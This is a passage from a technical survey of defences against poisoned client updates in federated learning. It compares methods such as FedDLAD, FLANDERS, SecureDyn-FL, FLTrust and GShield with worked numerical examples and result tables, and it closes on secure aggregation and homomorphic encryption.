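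Gangwal and colleagues also varied α on MNIST under the Min-Max attack. Krum, trimmed mean and the median improved as clients' data became more alike, while KeTS stayed roughly constant. They label the measure "detection accuracy" in their plot, but their stated metric is the accuracy of the trained model, and they report no false positive rate. However, accuracy without an attack was nearly unchanged, which suggests that KeTS excluded few honest clients whose data the model needed.

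That may not last in longer training, because a trust score can never rise. If an honest client's successive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and lie 0.1 apart, its score falls by 0.02 per round. The score reaches zero after 50 rounds, the length of the experiments, and the server never samples the client again. The models were also far from fully trained, since 84% accuracy is low for MNIST. Early in training, a client's updates tend to point the same way, which makes honest clients look consistent. The server could also exclude a client at once if its data suddenly changed.

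KeTS misses some attacks for the same reason it tolerates unusual clients. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that a client training on flipped labels sends consistent updates and would appear honest. They suggest adding the median or trimmed mean to deal with this, but those rules would bring back the original problem with honest minorities.

### Attacks that exploit the differences

An attacker can exploit skew without inventing an update. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, every malicious client copies the same honest client's update. The attackers choose a client whose updates lie far out along the direction in which honest updates vary most. If five attackers copy one of 20 honest clients, that client's weight in a plain average rises from 5% to 24%. No test of individual updates can separate the copies from the original, though a search for near-duplicates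 may find the group.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on balanced MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. When honest clients had similar data, all the rules reached 90% to 93%. When the researchers sorted the data by label, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum, 64% under the median and 79% under the geometric median, while plain averaging still reached 93%. The attack gives one client too much weight. Averaging tolerates this well, but a rule that searches for the centre of the group can end up treating that client as typical.

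Skew also makes backdoors harder to detect. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and with half of the clients taking part in each round. The table gives the backdoor's success rate followed by ordinary accuracy, both in percent. MultiMetrics combines two measures of distance with cosine similarity.

| Defence | IID | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
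|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 / 80.2 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 85.4 / 77.8 |
| Krum | 1.1 / 69.5 | 0.6 / 44.9 | 2.1 / 45.6 |
| FLAME | 0.9 / 77.2 | 16.0 / 72.4 | 78.3 / 72.8 |
| MultiMetrics | 5.0 / 78.8 | 29.6 / 75.1 | 78.6 / 72.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.3 / 78.0 | 2.2 / 73.1 | 50.7 / 77.5 |
| FedDLAD | 3.3 / 79.3 | 3.8 / 75.1 | 2.5 / 74.6 |

FLAME and MultiMetrics worked well on IID data and hardly at all at α = 0.5. Krum still blocked the backdoor, but its ordinary accuracy fell to about 45%. FLTrust did worst on IID data, so skew does not explain every difference in the table. The paper does not specify the attack used for the two non-IID columns or report variation between runs. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) states that similarity-based and trusted-data defences both become much less effective when client data are highly non-IID.

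FedDLAD assumes that its first test will make mistakes in both directions and tries to correct them in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distances between the clients' models. A method called the connectivity-based outlier factor then scores how poorly each model connects to its neighbours, and the server divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the range between the first and third quartiles of all clients' updates and extends it by a multiple of its width. It reverses the sign of any value outside the extended range.
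3. It averages the trusted updates and "pardons" a limited number of untrusted clients whose updates have the highest positive cosine similarity to that average.

Ding and colleagues tested what each step contributes. On IID data, the first step alone held the backdoor's success rate to 0.5% or less on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On non-IID data, the rates were 96%, 86% and 50%. Adding the second step cut them to 1.8%, 1.8% and 8.2%. The pardon then raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, but also raised the backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 1.8% to 3.5%.

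The second step accounts for most of the method's effect on non-IID data, but it can distort the updates of honest clients in the minority. In the example with eight 0s and two 1s, both quartiles are 0, so the accepted range contains only 0 and the server turns each 1 into −1. If it trusts all ten clients, the average becomes −0.2, which is further from the correct value of 0.2 than the 0 it would get by ignoring the two clients. Real updates vary more than this, which widens the accepted range, but a value that only a few clients share is always at risk of falling outside it.

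Ding and colleagues call the wrongful rejection of honest clients "benign exclusion". They report no false positive rate and no test without attackers, so the accuracy gained from the pardon is only indirect evidence of how often benign exclusion occurs.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are both meant to make the updates more alike before a robust rule compares them. In bucketing, the server can average random groups of any size s, not just pairs.

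Suppose that of 21 honest clients, 11 report 1 and 10 report −1. The average is about 0.05, but the median is 1. If the server first pairs the clients at random and averages each pair, many pairs contain one client of each kind and average 0. The median of the pair averages is then almost always 0, which is close to the overall average.

Bucketing with s clients per bucket reduces the variance between honest averages by a factor of s, but one attacker can contaminate a whole bucket. With five attackers among 25 clients, buckets of two produce 13 averages, of which at most five are contaminated. Buckets of three produce only nine averages, and a majority of them may be contaminated. The server therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the number of attackers to choose s. An auditor also loses some ability to identify attackers, because any client in a bucket could be responsible for a suspicious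 average.

In the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, buckets of two also raised accuracy under the mimic attack, from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the median and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. In another test, Krum without buckets almost always selected the update of a malicious client that had trained on flipped labels, while larger buckets spread its selections more evenly across clients.

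Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object in *Fixing by Mixing* that random buckets can turn out badly in a particular round. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. If f of the n clients may be malicious, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Like Krum, this requires computing the distance between every pair of updates.

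With f = 4 in the example of 21 clients, each update is replaced by an average of 17 updates. An update of 1 becomes (11 − 6)/17 = 0.29, and an update of −1 becomes (7 − 10)/17 = −0.18. The median falls from 1 to 0.29, closer to the true average of 0.05.

The guarantee assumes that the server knows f, that f is below half of n, and that honest clients' disagreement is bounded. Let κ be a number such that a rule's squared error is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates. After mixing, this number becomes at most

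$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1) .$$

For the usual robust rules, the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers, as the lower bound does. Allouah and colleagues call this optimal, but the error matches the lower bound only up to a constant factor. The formula can give a smaller κ than before only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious.

In their experiments, the improvement went well beyond that. They trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and α = 0.1. The table shows each combination's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

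| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Nearest-neighbour mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but bucketing was sometimes better against individual attacks. With the geometric median, for example, bucketing reached 91.3% accuracy under sign flipping, compared with 86.3% for mixing. Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points in its worst case. Losses at the end of training may be larger, because the study uses the highest accuracy that each model reached at any step.

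Neither method resolves the ambiguity in the example with eight 0s and two 1s. With buckets of two, the median is always 0, which is right only if the two clients that sent 1s are malicious, while with buckets of five it is always 0.2, which is right only if they are honest. Nearest-neighbour mixing with f = 2 turns each 1 into 0.25 and leaves the 0s unchanged, so the median is again 0. The choice of s or f therefore determines in advance which of the two cases the server will get wrong.

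### Clustering clients before testing

An auditor can also cluster clients with similar updates and test each client only against its own cluster. In the example with 40 clients near 0 and ten near 6, the attacker at −5 would fall into the larger cluster and stand out, while all ten clients with the rare class could stay. The clustering is meant to make the comparison fair, so the auditor does not reject a cluster for being small.

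This approach assumes that every group has an honest majority, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If 11 attackers imitate the 10 clients near 6, they make up only 18% of the 61 clients in the round but outnumber the honest clients in that group. The auditor would then treat the attackers as normal.

Small groups also weaken the tests. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five clients per feature for a robust covariance estimate, so a group of ten supports an estimate for only one feature. In a consortium of ten hospitals, a hospital with unusual patients may have no group.

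Some groups may consist only of attackers, and their updates can look as consistent as those of honest clients with a shared speciality. The server can train a separate model for each group so that a malicious group cannot affect the others. But clients with rare data would then receive a model trained on few examples, and the other groups' models would not benefit from the rare data.

### Who bears the errors

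An average false positive rate can hide large differences between clients. In the 50-client example, the test based on the median and MAD flags about 20% of honest clients overall, but the rate is near zero for the 40 similar clients and 98% for the ten that hold the rare class. As a result, the model would learn almost nothing about the rare class. If all 50 clients were equally likely to be flagged, each would miss some rounds, but the model would still learn from all of them.

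The exclusion can also sustain itself. When the server rejects a client, the model does not learn from that client's data, so it still makes large errors on that data in the next round and the client's next update is large again. Meanwhile, accepted clients' updates shrink as the model fits their data. The rejected client may stand out more with each round, even though it has done nothing differently.

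Excluding an honest client does more harm when no other client has similar data. Gangwal and colleagues point out that under strong skew, a single excluded client may hold most of the examples of a class. In KeTS, a client whose score reaches zero cannot rejoin to contribute updates trained on those examples.

The pardon in FedDLAD restores the untrusted clients that most resemble the trusted average, so it may not reach the clients that need it most. An honest client with truly different data, such as a hospital that treats an unusual disease, is among the last to benefit and is less likely to be pardoned than an attacker who imitates the majority.

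Reducing a suspect's weight is less drastic than rejecting its update. In the ten-client example, giving the two unusual clients half weight produces an average of 1/9. This limits the error to 0.11 whether the two are honest or malicious, compared with 0.2 from wrongly accepting or rejecting both. The compromise is reasonable against untargeted attacks, but a backdoor may still work at half weight. Rejecting unusual clients can also help a backdoor attacker, since they may be the only clients with data that would correct the model's error on rare inputs.

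## Comparing updates with past rounds or trusted data

Suppose two clients in a round both send updates that lie five standard deviations from the centre. One is a hospital with unusual patients that has sent similar updates since training began. The other sent ordinary updates until this round. An auditor cannot tell them apart from the current updates alone, but if it kept the earlier ones, it can see that only the second client changed. If the server also holds some correctly labelled examples, it can train on them and check whether a client's update points in roughly the same direction as the resulting update.

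Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound on the damage attackers can do assumes that the server has no other information about who is honest, so a server that uses past rounds or trusted data may be able to keep the damage below that bound. But an attacker who was malicious from the first round has as steady a record as the hospital, and trusted examples are little help in judging the hospital if they include no patients like its own.

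A record of past rounds can also reveal shifts too small to notice in a single round. Suppose an attacker shifts one feature by half a standard deviation every round, and the random variation is independent between rounds. Averaging over 36 rounds reduces the standard deviation to a sixth, so the shift equals three standard deviations of the average. However, averaging also makes an honest client stand out if its data differ slightly from everyone else's.

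To compare a client's updates over time, the auditor also needs the same clients to return often. If the server samples ten of 100 clients at random each round, on average only one of the ten took part in the previous round. Methods based on history therefore suit consortia of organisations, which take part in every round, better than networks of phones.

### Predicting the next update

An honest client's data usually stay the same while the model changes a little each round, which makes its training fairly predictable. FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues published in 2022, predicts a client's gradient from its previous one:

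$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest change to the global model, and $\hat H_t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. The client's score is the distance between the predicted and actual gradients, normalised and averaged over several rounds.

In a model with one parameter, a Hessian of 2 and a latest change of −0.1, the prediction for a client whose previous gradient was 0.8 is 0.6. An honest client that sends 0.65 has an error of 0.05, while one that starts flipping its gradient's sign and sends −0.65 has an error of 1.25. A client that flipped the sign in both rounds is harder to spot. Its previous gradient was −0.8, so the prediction is −1.0, and sending −0.65 gives an error of only 0.35.

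FLDetector uses the same Hessian estimate for every client, although clients with different data have different Hessians. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, give this as one reason why it struggles with non-IID data. Their own filter, FLANDERS, forecasts all clients' models together. It arranges them in a table $\Theta_t$ with one row per parameter and one column per client, and assumes that

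$$\Theta_t \approx A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

where A describes how parameters influence one another and B does the same for clients. In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It fits A and B to recent rounds, using a random sample of 500 parameters to keep the computation manageable.
2. It forecasts each client's model and scores the client by the distance between the forecast and the model it sent. If the client missed the previous round, the score is its distance from the current global model, which is simply the length of its update.
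3. It keeps the k clients with the lowest scores.
4. Before the next fit, it replaces each rejected model with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model, so that poisoned values do not enter the record.

The experiments used 100 clients, all taking part in each of 50 rounds, with the data divided among them by a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. The attacker corrupted a new random set of clients in each round. The table gives the percentage of flagged clients that were malicious when 20% of all clients were malicious, first for FLANDERS and then for FLDetector.

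| Dataset | Noise | Small shift | Fang | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22 | 13 / 20 | 100 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 21 | 100 / 18 | 13 / 21 | 100 / 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 21 | 100 / 21 | 58 / 22 | 100 / 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 21 |

FLDetector did no better than flagging clients at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The test was unfavourable to FLDetector because it averages scores over several rounds, which helps only if the same clients stay malicious. These figures come from the designers of a competing method and do not show how FLDetector performs against a fixed group of attackers.

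FLANDERS was nearly perfect except against Fang's attack, where it did worse than random on two datasets. The noise attack was easy to detect because its noise had a standard deviation of 10 per parameter, which gave malicious models an average score of 211 on MNIST, compared with 1.2 for honest ones. The small-shift attack is a more informative test, with average scores of 1.86 for malicious models and 1.35 for honest ones.

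When 80% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS identified every attacker in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Combining it with plain averaging raised the best accuracy on MNIST from 11–21% to 75–84%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 32%.

In every result that Gabrielli and colleagues report, the filter's precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) equals its recall (the share of malicious clients that were flagged). This happens when the server flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers, so k was probably set from the true number of attackers, although they say the filter does not require that number.

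There is also too little data to determine the forecasting model's matrix A. With 500 sampled parameters, A has 250,000 entries, but the two past transitions used to fit it supply only 100,000 numbers. Many different matrices can therefore reproduce those transitions exactly, so a close fit is weak evidence that the model will predict the next round well.

In the first round, FLANDERS has no history, so it has to rely on a robust aggregation rule, which fails if most clients are malicious. The attack starts in round one according to the description of the experiments, but in round three according to a plot of accuracy with 80% malicious clients. Starting in round three would give the filter two clean rounds to learn from.

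An attacker who knows which 500 parameters the server samples can make FLANDERS rank malicious models above honest ones by submitting the forecast itself. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this with 20 clients over 20 rounds. Adding FLANDERS to plain averaging lowered accuracy from 78% to 65% on MNIST and from 25% to 10% on CIFAR-10, because the malicious models matched the forecasts better than honest ones did. When the attacker guessed the wrong parameters, adding the filter lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The server should therefore keep its choice of parameters secret.

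### SecureDyn-FL's audit, step by step

Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, combine history with the two statistical tools described earlier, the Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance. Their clients are connected devices that train a model to recognise malicious network traffic. They also encrypt their updates. In each round t, the auditor takes five steps:

1. **Blend the mixture.** It fits a Gaussian mixture to the new updates and combines the new parameters with the old ones, $\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$, with α between 0 and 1.
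2. **Measure the distance.** It assigns each client to a cluster and computes the client's Mahalanobis distance $MD_i(t)$ from that cluster's mean.
3. **Measure the change.** It computes $\Delta MD_i = |MD_i(t) - MD_i(t-1)|$, on the assumption that honest clients' distances are fairly stable.
4. **Apply three thresholds.** It sets limits on the update's length, on the Mahalanobis distance and on the change in that distance, and adjusts them as training proceeds.
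5. **Decide.** It accepts updates within all three limits, gives less weight to those that moderately exceed them, and rejects those far outside.

Blending prevents a single odd round from moving the clusters far. With α at 0.9, an old centre of 0 and a new estimate of 1 give a centre of only 0.1. But blending only delays a sustained attack. If attackers keep the new estimate at 1, the centre reaches 0.90 after 22 rounds.

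The server also has to match old clusters with new ones, because a mixture model numbers them arbitrarily. Suppose the clusters have centres at 0 and 5, and the new fit returns the same centres in reverse order. With α = 0.5, blending them by number would put both centres at 2.5. Soomro and colleagues do not explain how they match clusters, or how they blend two mixtures when the number of clusters changes.

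Comparing each client with its own cluster protects honest clients in the minority, but colluding clients can form a cluster too, and none of the three thresholds checks whether a cluster is malicious.

Like KeTS, the change in distance misses a client that attacks steadily and can penalise an honest client whose data changed. It also ignores direction, so a client that moves from two standard deviations on one side of the centre to two on the other has a change of zero.

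The distance threshold is

$$T_{MD} = k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{normal}}$ is the standard deviation of honest clients' distances. This formula leaves out their average. With ten independent Gaussian features, honest distances average about 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The familiar choice of k = 3 would set the limit at 2.1 and flag about 93% of honest clients. Accepting 99% of them would take a k of about 6.9, and the right value changes with the number of features. The paper's list of experimental settings gives no value for k or α.

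The reduced weights in step 5 are not defined either. The formula for the global model includes each update in full or leaves it out, then divides the sum by the total number of clients, including rejected ones. If the auditor rejects half the clients, the model takes a step of only half the normal size.

### What SecureDyn-FL's results measure

In the main experiments, 20 clients took part in all 50 rounds. The clients trained on a reduced version of N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from nine household and office devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE malware. In one scenario, half the clients held only normal traffic and half held only attack traffic. The table gives the trained model's accuracy in that scenario, followed by the attack's success rate, both in percent. ShieldFL is a defence based on cosine similarity.

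| Poisoning attack | Plain averaging | ShieldFL | FLTrust | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Normal traffic relabelled as attacks | 98.6 / 2.4 | 46.4 / 100 | 46.4 / 100 | 96.0 / 0.6 |
| Attacks relabelled as normal traffic | 92.6 / 13.7 | 94.5 / 13.5 | 75.1 / 61.3 | 98.1 / 7.4 |
| Both | 83.9 / 15.6 | 97.5 / 3.4 | 47.0 / 51.7 | 96.9 / 4.2 |
| Enlarged updates | 46.4 / 50.9 | 46.4 / 52.4 | 46.4 / 51.7 | 98.2 / 3.4 |
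| Identical poisoned models | 46.0 / 52.7 | 94.4 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 1.0 | 99.0 / 4.1 |

The 99.01% "detection accuracy" in the abstract comes from the last row. It measures how often the finished model correctly classifies network traffic, not how often the auditor finds poisoned clients. It is higher than the 98.4% the model reached without poisoning, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs.

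SecureDyn-FL was the only method in the table to stay above 96% accuracy in every row, but it was not the best on every measure, despite the claim that it was. Plain averaging was more accurate when nobody attacked and when attackers relabelled normal traffic. ShieldFL did slightly better against attackers who flipped both labels, and FLTrust had a lower attack success rate than SecureDyn-FL in the last row.

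In a separate test, Soomro and colleagues compared the system with a version that had no audit or other defence. When half the clients were malicious, the data were non-IID and the attack was untargeted, accuracy was 96.7% with the defence and 76.1% without it. This suggests that the defence as a whole helps, but the test doesn't show whether the mixture, the distance or the change between rounds is responsible.

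The only direct evidence about the auditor is a set of ROC curves, which plot the share of malicious clients caught against the share of honest clients wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The curves come from KDDCup, a dataset missing from the description of the experimental setup. The paper gives no false positive rate at the thresholds the system uses. A model trained on only normal or only attack traffic could not have reached 98%, so the auditor must have accepted some clients from each half of the split data. It may still have rejected many honest clients.

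Another comparison, with four other intrusion detection systems, is even weaker because its plots of accuracy over time use synthetic curves based on those systems' reported final accuracies.

The abstract presents the audit as a way to catch "stealthy and adaptive" attacks, yet the threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks. It also excludes collusion between clients, although clients would normally have to coordinate to submit identical poisoned models, as in the last row of the table. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about an attacker who knows the three thresholds and stays within them.

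The paper also contradicts itself about whether the auditor needs labelled examples of attacks. It claims to detect attacks without them, but in its theoretical analysis the auditor starts by collecting gradients labelled as honest or malicious, divides them into training and validation sets, and fits a mixture that initially has two clusters. If the experiments used such labels, the auditor may have learned from the same kinds of attack it was later tested on, and its results might not carry over to new kinds.

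### Comparing updates with trusted examples

FLTrust, a defence from 2020, gives the server a small dataset that it trusts. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$ and gives client i the score

$$s_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big).$$

It then rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores. An update that points away from the reference gets no weight, and enlarging an update has no effect.

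Suppose the reference is (3, 4) and four clients send these updates:

| Client | Update | Score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Honest, unusual data | (−4, 3) | 0 | (−4, 3) |
| Malicious, reversed | (−30, −40) | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| Malicious, partly aligned | (50, 0) | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

The server blocks the reversed update and shrinks the partly aligned one to a tenth of its length. But it also ignores the second honest client's update and keeps a malicious client's update, so the combined update is about (4.4, 1.8). If the trusted examples had included data like the second client's, the reference would have pointed further in that client's direction.

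This dependence may explain why FLTrust's results vary so much. In tests by Soomro and colleagues, it performed excellently against identical poisoned models but failed completely when attackers relabelled normal traffic, an attack that barely affected plain averaging. The study does not describe the trusted data used for FLTrust, so poor trusted data is only one possible explanation.

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) use public data to examine how each client's model processes known inputs. The server first trains a reference model on part of the data. It records each input along with the output of the model's last convolutional layer and the class probability. It then trains an auditor model, a one-class support vector machine, to learn a boundary around these normal records.

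To test a client, the server loads the client's weights into the reference model, runs the remaining public examples through it, and counts the percentage h of records that fall outside the boundary. It accepts the client if

$$h \le h_{\text{test}} + |h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the percentages for the reference model on the two parts of the public data. This test judges each client separately, so in principle it works even if most clients are malicious.

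The experiments used heartbeat recordings in five classes and sensor data from 14 everyday activities. There were two honest clients and one attacker, which tried four kinds of data poisoning and four kinds of model poisoning.

| Task | Limit | Honest clients | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 25% | 9.7% to 22.1% | 47.7% to 100% |
| Activities | 30% | 10.0% to 23.5% | 81.2% to 100% |

The auditor caught every attack and never flagged an honest client. The lowest attacker score, 47.7%, came from swapping the labels of only two heartbeat classes. But one honest client came within three percentage points of the limit, even though the honest clients differed only in that each had 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class. A hospital whose patients differ more could easily exceed the limit.

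The limit's tolerance is the gap between the auditor's results on the two parts of the public data, and is not based on how much honest clients differ. In the heartbeat test, that gap was ten percentage points. If the auditor had done equally well on both parts, the tolerance would have been zero and the limit would have fallen to 15%, below the scores of some honest clients in the table.

Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when new classes keep appearing or the data change quickly, as with rare diseases, new viruses and network intrusions. It also misses small amounts of poison, so many colluding clients could each add a little and together mount a successful attack. They assume that attackers know the whole detection system, but they tested only attacks that were not designed to evade it. They did not test backdoors, which may be especially hard for this method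 to detect because the public examples contain no trigger.

If the reference is unrepresentative, the auditor can reject honest clients even when they are the majority. Suppose the public heartbeat recordings come from one type of sensor and most clients have switched to another. The auditor could reject most of the honest clients, while a test that compares clients with one another would treat their updates as normal. An operator can check for this problem before rejecting anyone by running the auditor on already trusted clients and seeing whether their scores fall within the limit.

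### Trusting the opening rounds

*GShield* needs no separate dataset, but it assumes that the first few rounds contain no attackers. In these "safe rounds", the server computes the cosine similarities between clients' last-layer gradients and uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as normal and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarities. It then averages these values across the safe rounds to get a baseline mean μ and standard deviation σ. In later rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity score lies too many standard deviations from μ.

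The tests used 50 clients, half of them taking part in each round, with data divided among them by a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.5). Attackers relabelled one class as another. The table gives the percentage of examples from the attacked class that the final model still classified correctly after five safe rounds, with 25% of clients malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
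|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield did best on all four datasets. Its advantage was very large on CIC-Darknet2020 and modest on Fashion-MNIST. The published figures do not support the improvement of about 412% given for Fashion-MNIST in the accompanying text.

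A longer safe phase did not always help GShield, although more safe rounds should give a better baseline. Extending the phase from five rounds to 15 lowered GShield's result from 76.8% to 62.3% on CIC-Darknet2020 and from 97.9% to 88.4% on EMNIST. One possible reason is that the baseline stays fixed after the safe phase, while honest updates become less alike as training converges.

The clustering may also make the baseline too narrow, because k-means produces two clusters even when all clients are honest. Suppose honest similarity scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the server keeps only the upper half. That half has a higher mean than the full distribution and 60% of its standard deviation. If the server then rejected scores more than two standard deviations from this mean, it would reject about 36% of honest clients in later rounds.

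In the tests on network traffic, attackers joined only after the safe rounds, so the results do not show what happens if attackers are present during those rounds. Suppose honest similarity scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while attackers score 0.2. A clean baseline puts the attackers four standard deviations below the mean. If attackers make up 20% of the clients in the safe rounds and the clustering fails to separate them, the mean falls to 0.52 and the standard deviation rises to 0.19. The attackers are then only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean and pass a limit of two standard deviations. Since the baseline is fixed, they can continue to pass for the rest of training.

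An operator can reduce this risk by admitting only clients it has verified during the opening rounds. In an open system, an attacker who knows about the safe phase can join early.

### Testing across clients only after a warning

Most of the methods above examine clients for removal in every round, even when nobody is attacking. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues propose CustodianFL, a two-stage method that removes clients only after a warning.

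In the first stage, the server measures the cosine similarity of each client's model to the previous global model and to the client's own model from the previous round. If any similarity falls below a threshold γ, the second stage begins. Otherwise, the server accepts all clients. The second stage always runs in the first round because there is no history to compare with.

In the second stage, the server measures the distance $d_i$ of every client's model from the previous global model. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances and removes clients with

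$$d_i > \mu + \lambda\sigma .$$

With λ = 3, this is the three-standard-deviation rule. It applies only to large distances, so the server never removes a client for being unusually close to the global model.

If honest distances are Gaussian and the auditor knows their true mean and standard deviation, an honest client exceeds the limit 0.135% of the time. In a round of 50 honest clients, the auditor would flag at least one about 6.5% of the time. The first stage can prevent many of these errors, but only if it rarely raises false alarms. If each honest client independently triggers it 1% of the time, the second stage will run in about 40% of these rounds.

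The first stage compares whole models, which makes it insensitive to ordinary updates. If the global model has length 10 and a client's update has length 0.5, the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model is at least 0.9987, whatever the update's direction. Reversing an update that is perpendicular to the global model does not change this similarity. Unless γ is extremely close to 1, this comparison detects only large changes. The comparison with the client's previous model has a similar weakness when both models are close to the global one.

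Because the server estimates μ and σ from the same round, the second stage is also open to masking, and small rounds cap how many standard deviations a client can lie from the mean. A lone attacker among ten clients can reach at most 2.85, so a limit of three can never remove it. In a round of 50, five attackers at the same large distance can reach at most 2.97. Their vectors can differ, because the test uses only the length of the difference.

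Han and colleagues cite the central limit theorem to argue that clients' models tend towards a normal distribution even when their data differ, especially with at least 30 clients. But the theorem concerns sums and averages of many values, so adding clients does not make their individual distances normally distributed. If a minority of honest clients has much more data and sends longer updates, the distances can form two groups however many clients take part.

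The server sends the global model to every client, so an attacker who knows the method can calculate how similar its own model is to the global model before submitting it. To counter adaptive attacks, Han and colleagues replace the previous global model with an estimate that the server computes from submitted models using Multi-Krum. This makes the reference harder to predict but reintroduces Krum's bias toward typical clients. The attacker still knows its own previous model and can change gradually from one round to the next. If no client triggers the first stage, the comparison across clients never takes place.

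## Auditing updates that are encrypted

An auditor has to examine each client's update, but an update can reveal the data behind it. When a fully connected first layer trains on a single example x, the gradient for one unit's weights is δx and the gradient for its bias is δ, where δ depends on the error. Dividing the first by the second gives x. If the gradients are (0.1, 0.35) and 0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.7), which in a photograph would be the brightness of two pixels. Training on many examples combines their gradients, which makes reconstruction harder but not impossible. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call such reconstructions gradient inversion attacks and distinguish passive servers, which only analyse what clients send, from active ones, which also interfere with training.

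Clients can hide their updates from the server, but this also removes the evidence an auditor needs. Zhong and Wang (2023), in *PROFL*, describe a conflict between privacy rules, which forbid access to clients' gradients, and robust methods, which require it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, write that privacy protection tries to make clients' data indistinguishable, whereas most defences work by telling them apart.

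### Secure aggregation

In a common version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask for every parameter, so that the server learns only the sum of the updates. One client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, which makes each masked value look completely random. Here is an example for one parameter, with values that wrap around at 100:

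| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +17 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40, +88 | 53 |
| C | −2 | −17, −88 | 93 |

The values sent add up to 206, which wraps around to 6, the sum of the true values. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so in practical protocols the remaining clients help the server remove them.

When updates are encrypted, the server can test only their sum. It can measure the new model's accuracy on held-out data. This may expose an untargeted attack but not a backdoor, and it does not identify the attacker. The server also cannot clip individual updates, so model replacement works as well as it does under plain averaging.

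As a compromise, the server can run secure aggregation within small random groups and compare the groups' sums. In a group of five, the standard deviation of the sum of honest updates is √5 times that of a single update. A malicious update four standard deviations from the mean then shifts its group's sum by only 1.8 standard deviations, and the auditor does not know which of the five clients sent it. Larger groups give clients more privacy but make attackers harder to detect.

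### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. An additively homomorphic scheme allows it to add two hidden numbers and to multiply a hidden number by a known constant. In Paillier's cryptosystem, a widely used example, n is the product of two secret primes, r is a fresh random number, and the encryption of m is

$$E(m) = (1+n)^m\, r^n \bmod n^2 .$$

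Multiplying two encryptions adds their exponents, so E(a)·E(b) is an encryption of a + b. Raising E(a) to the power c gives an encryption of c·a. In a toy version with n = 15, 53 is an encryption of 3 and 223 is an encryption of 4. Their product modulo 225 is 119, which the key holder decrypts to 7. In practice, n needs at least 3,072 bits.

The server can therefore compute any weighted sum of an update's coordinates, as long as it knows the weights:

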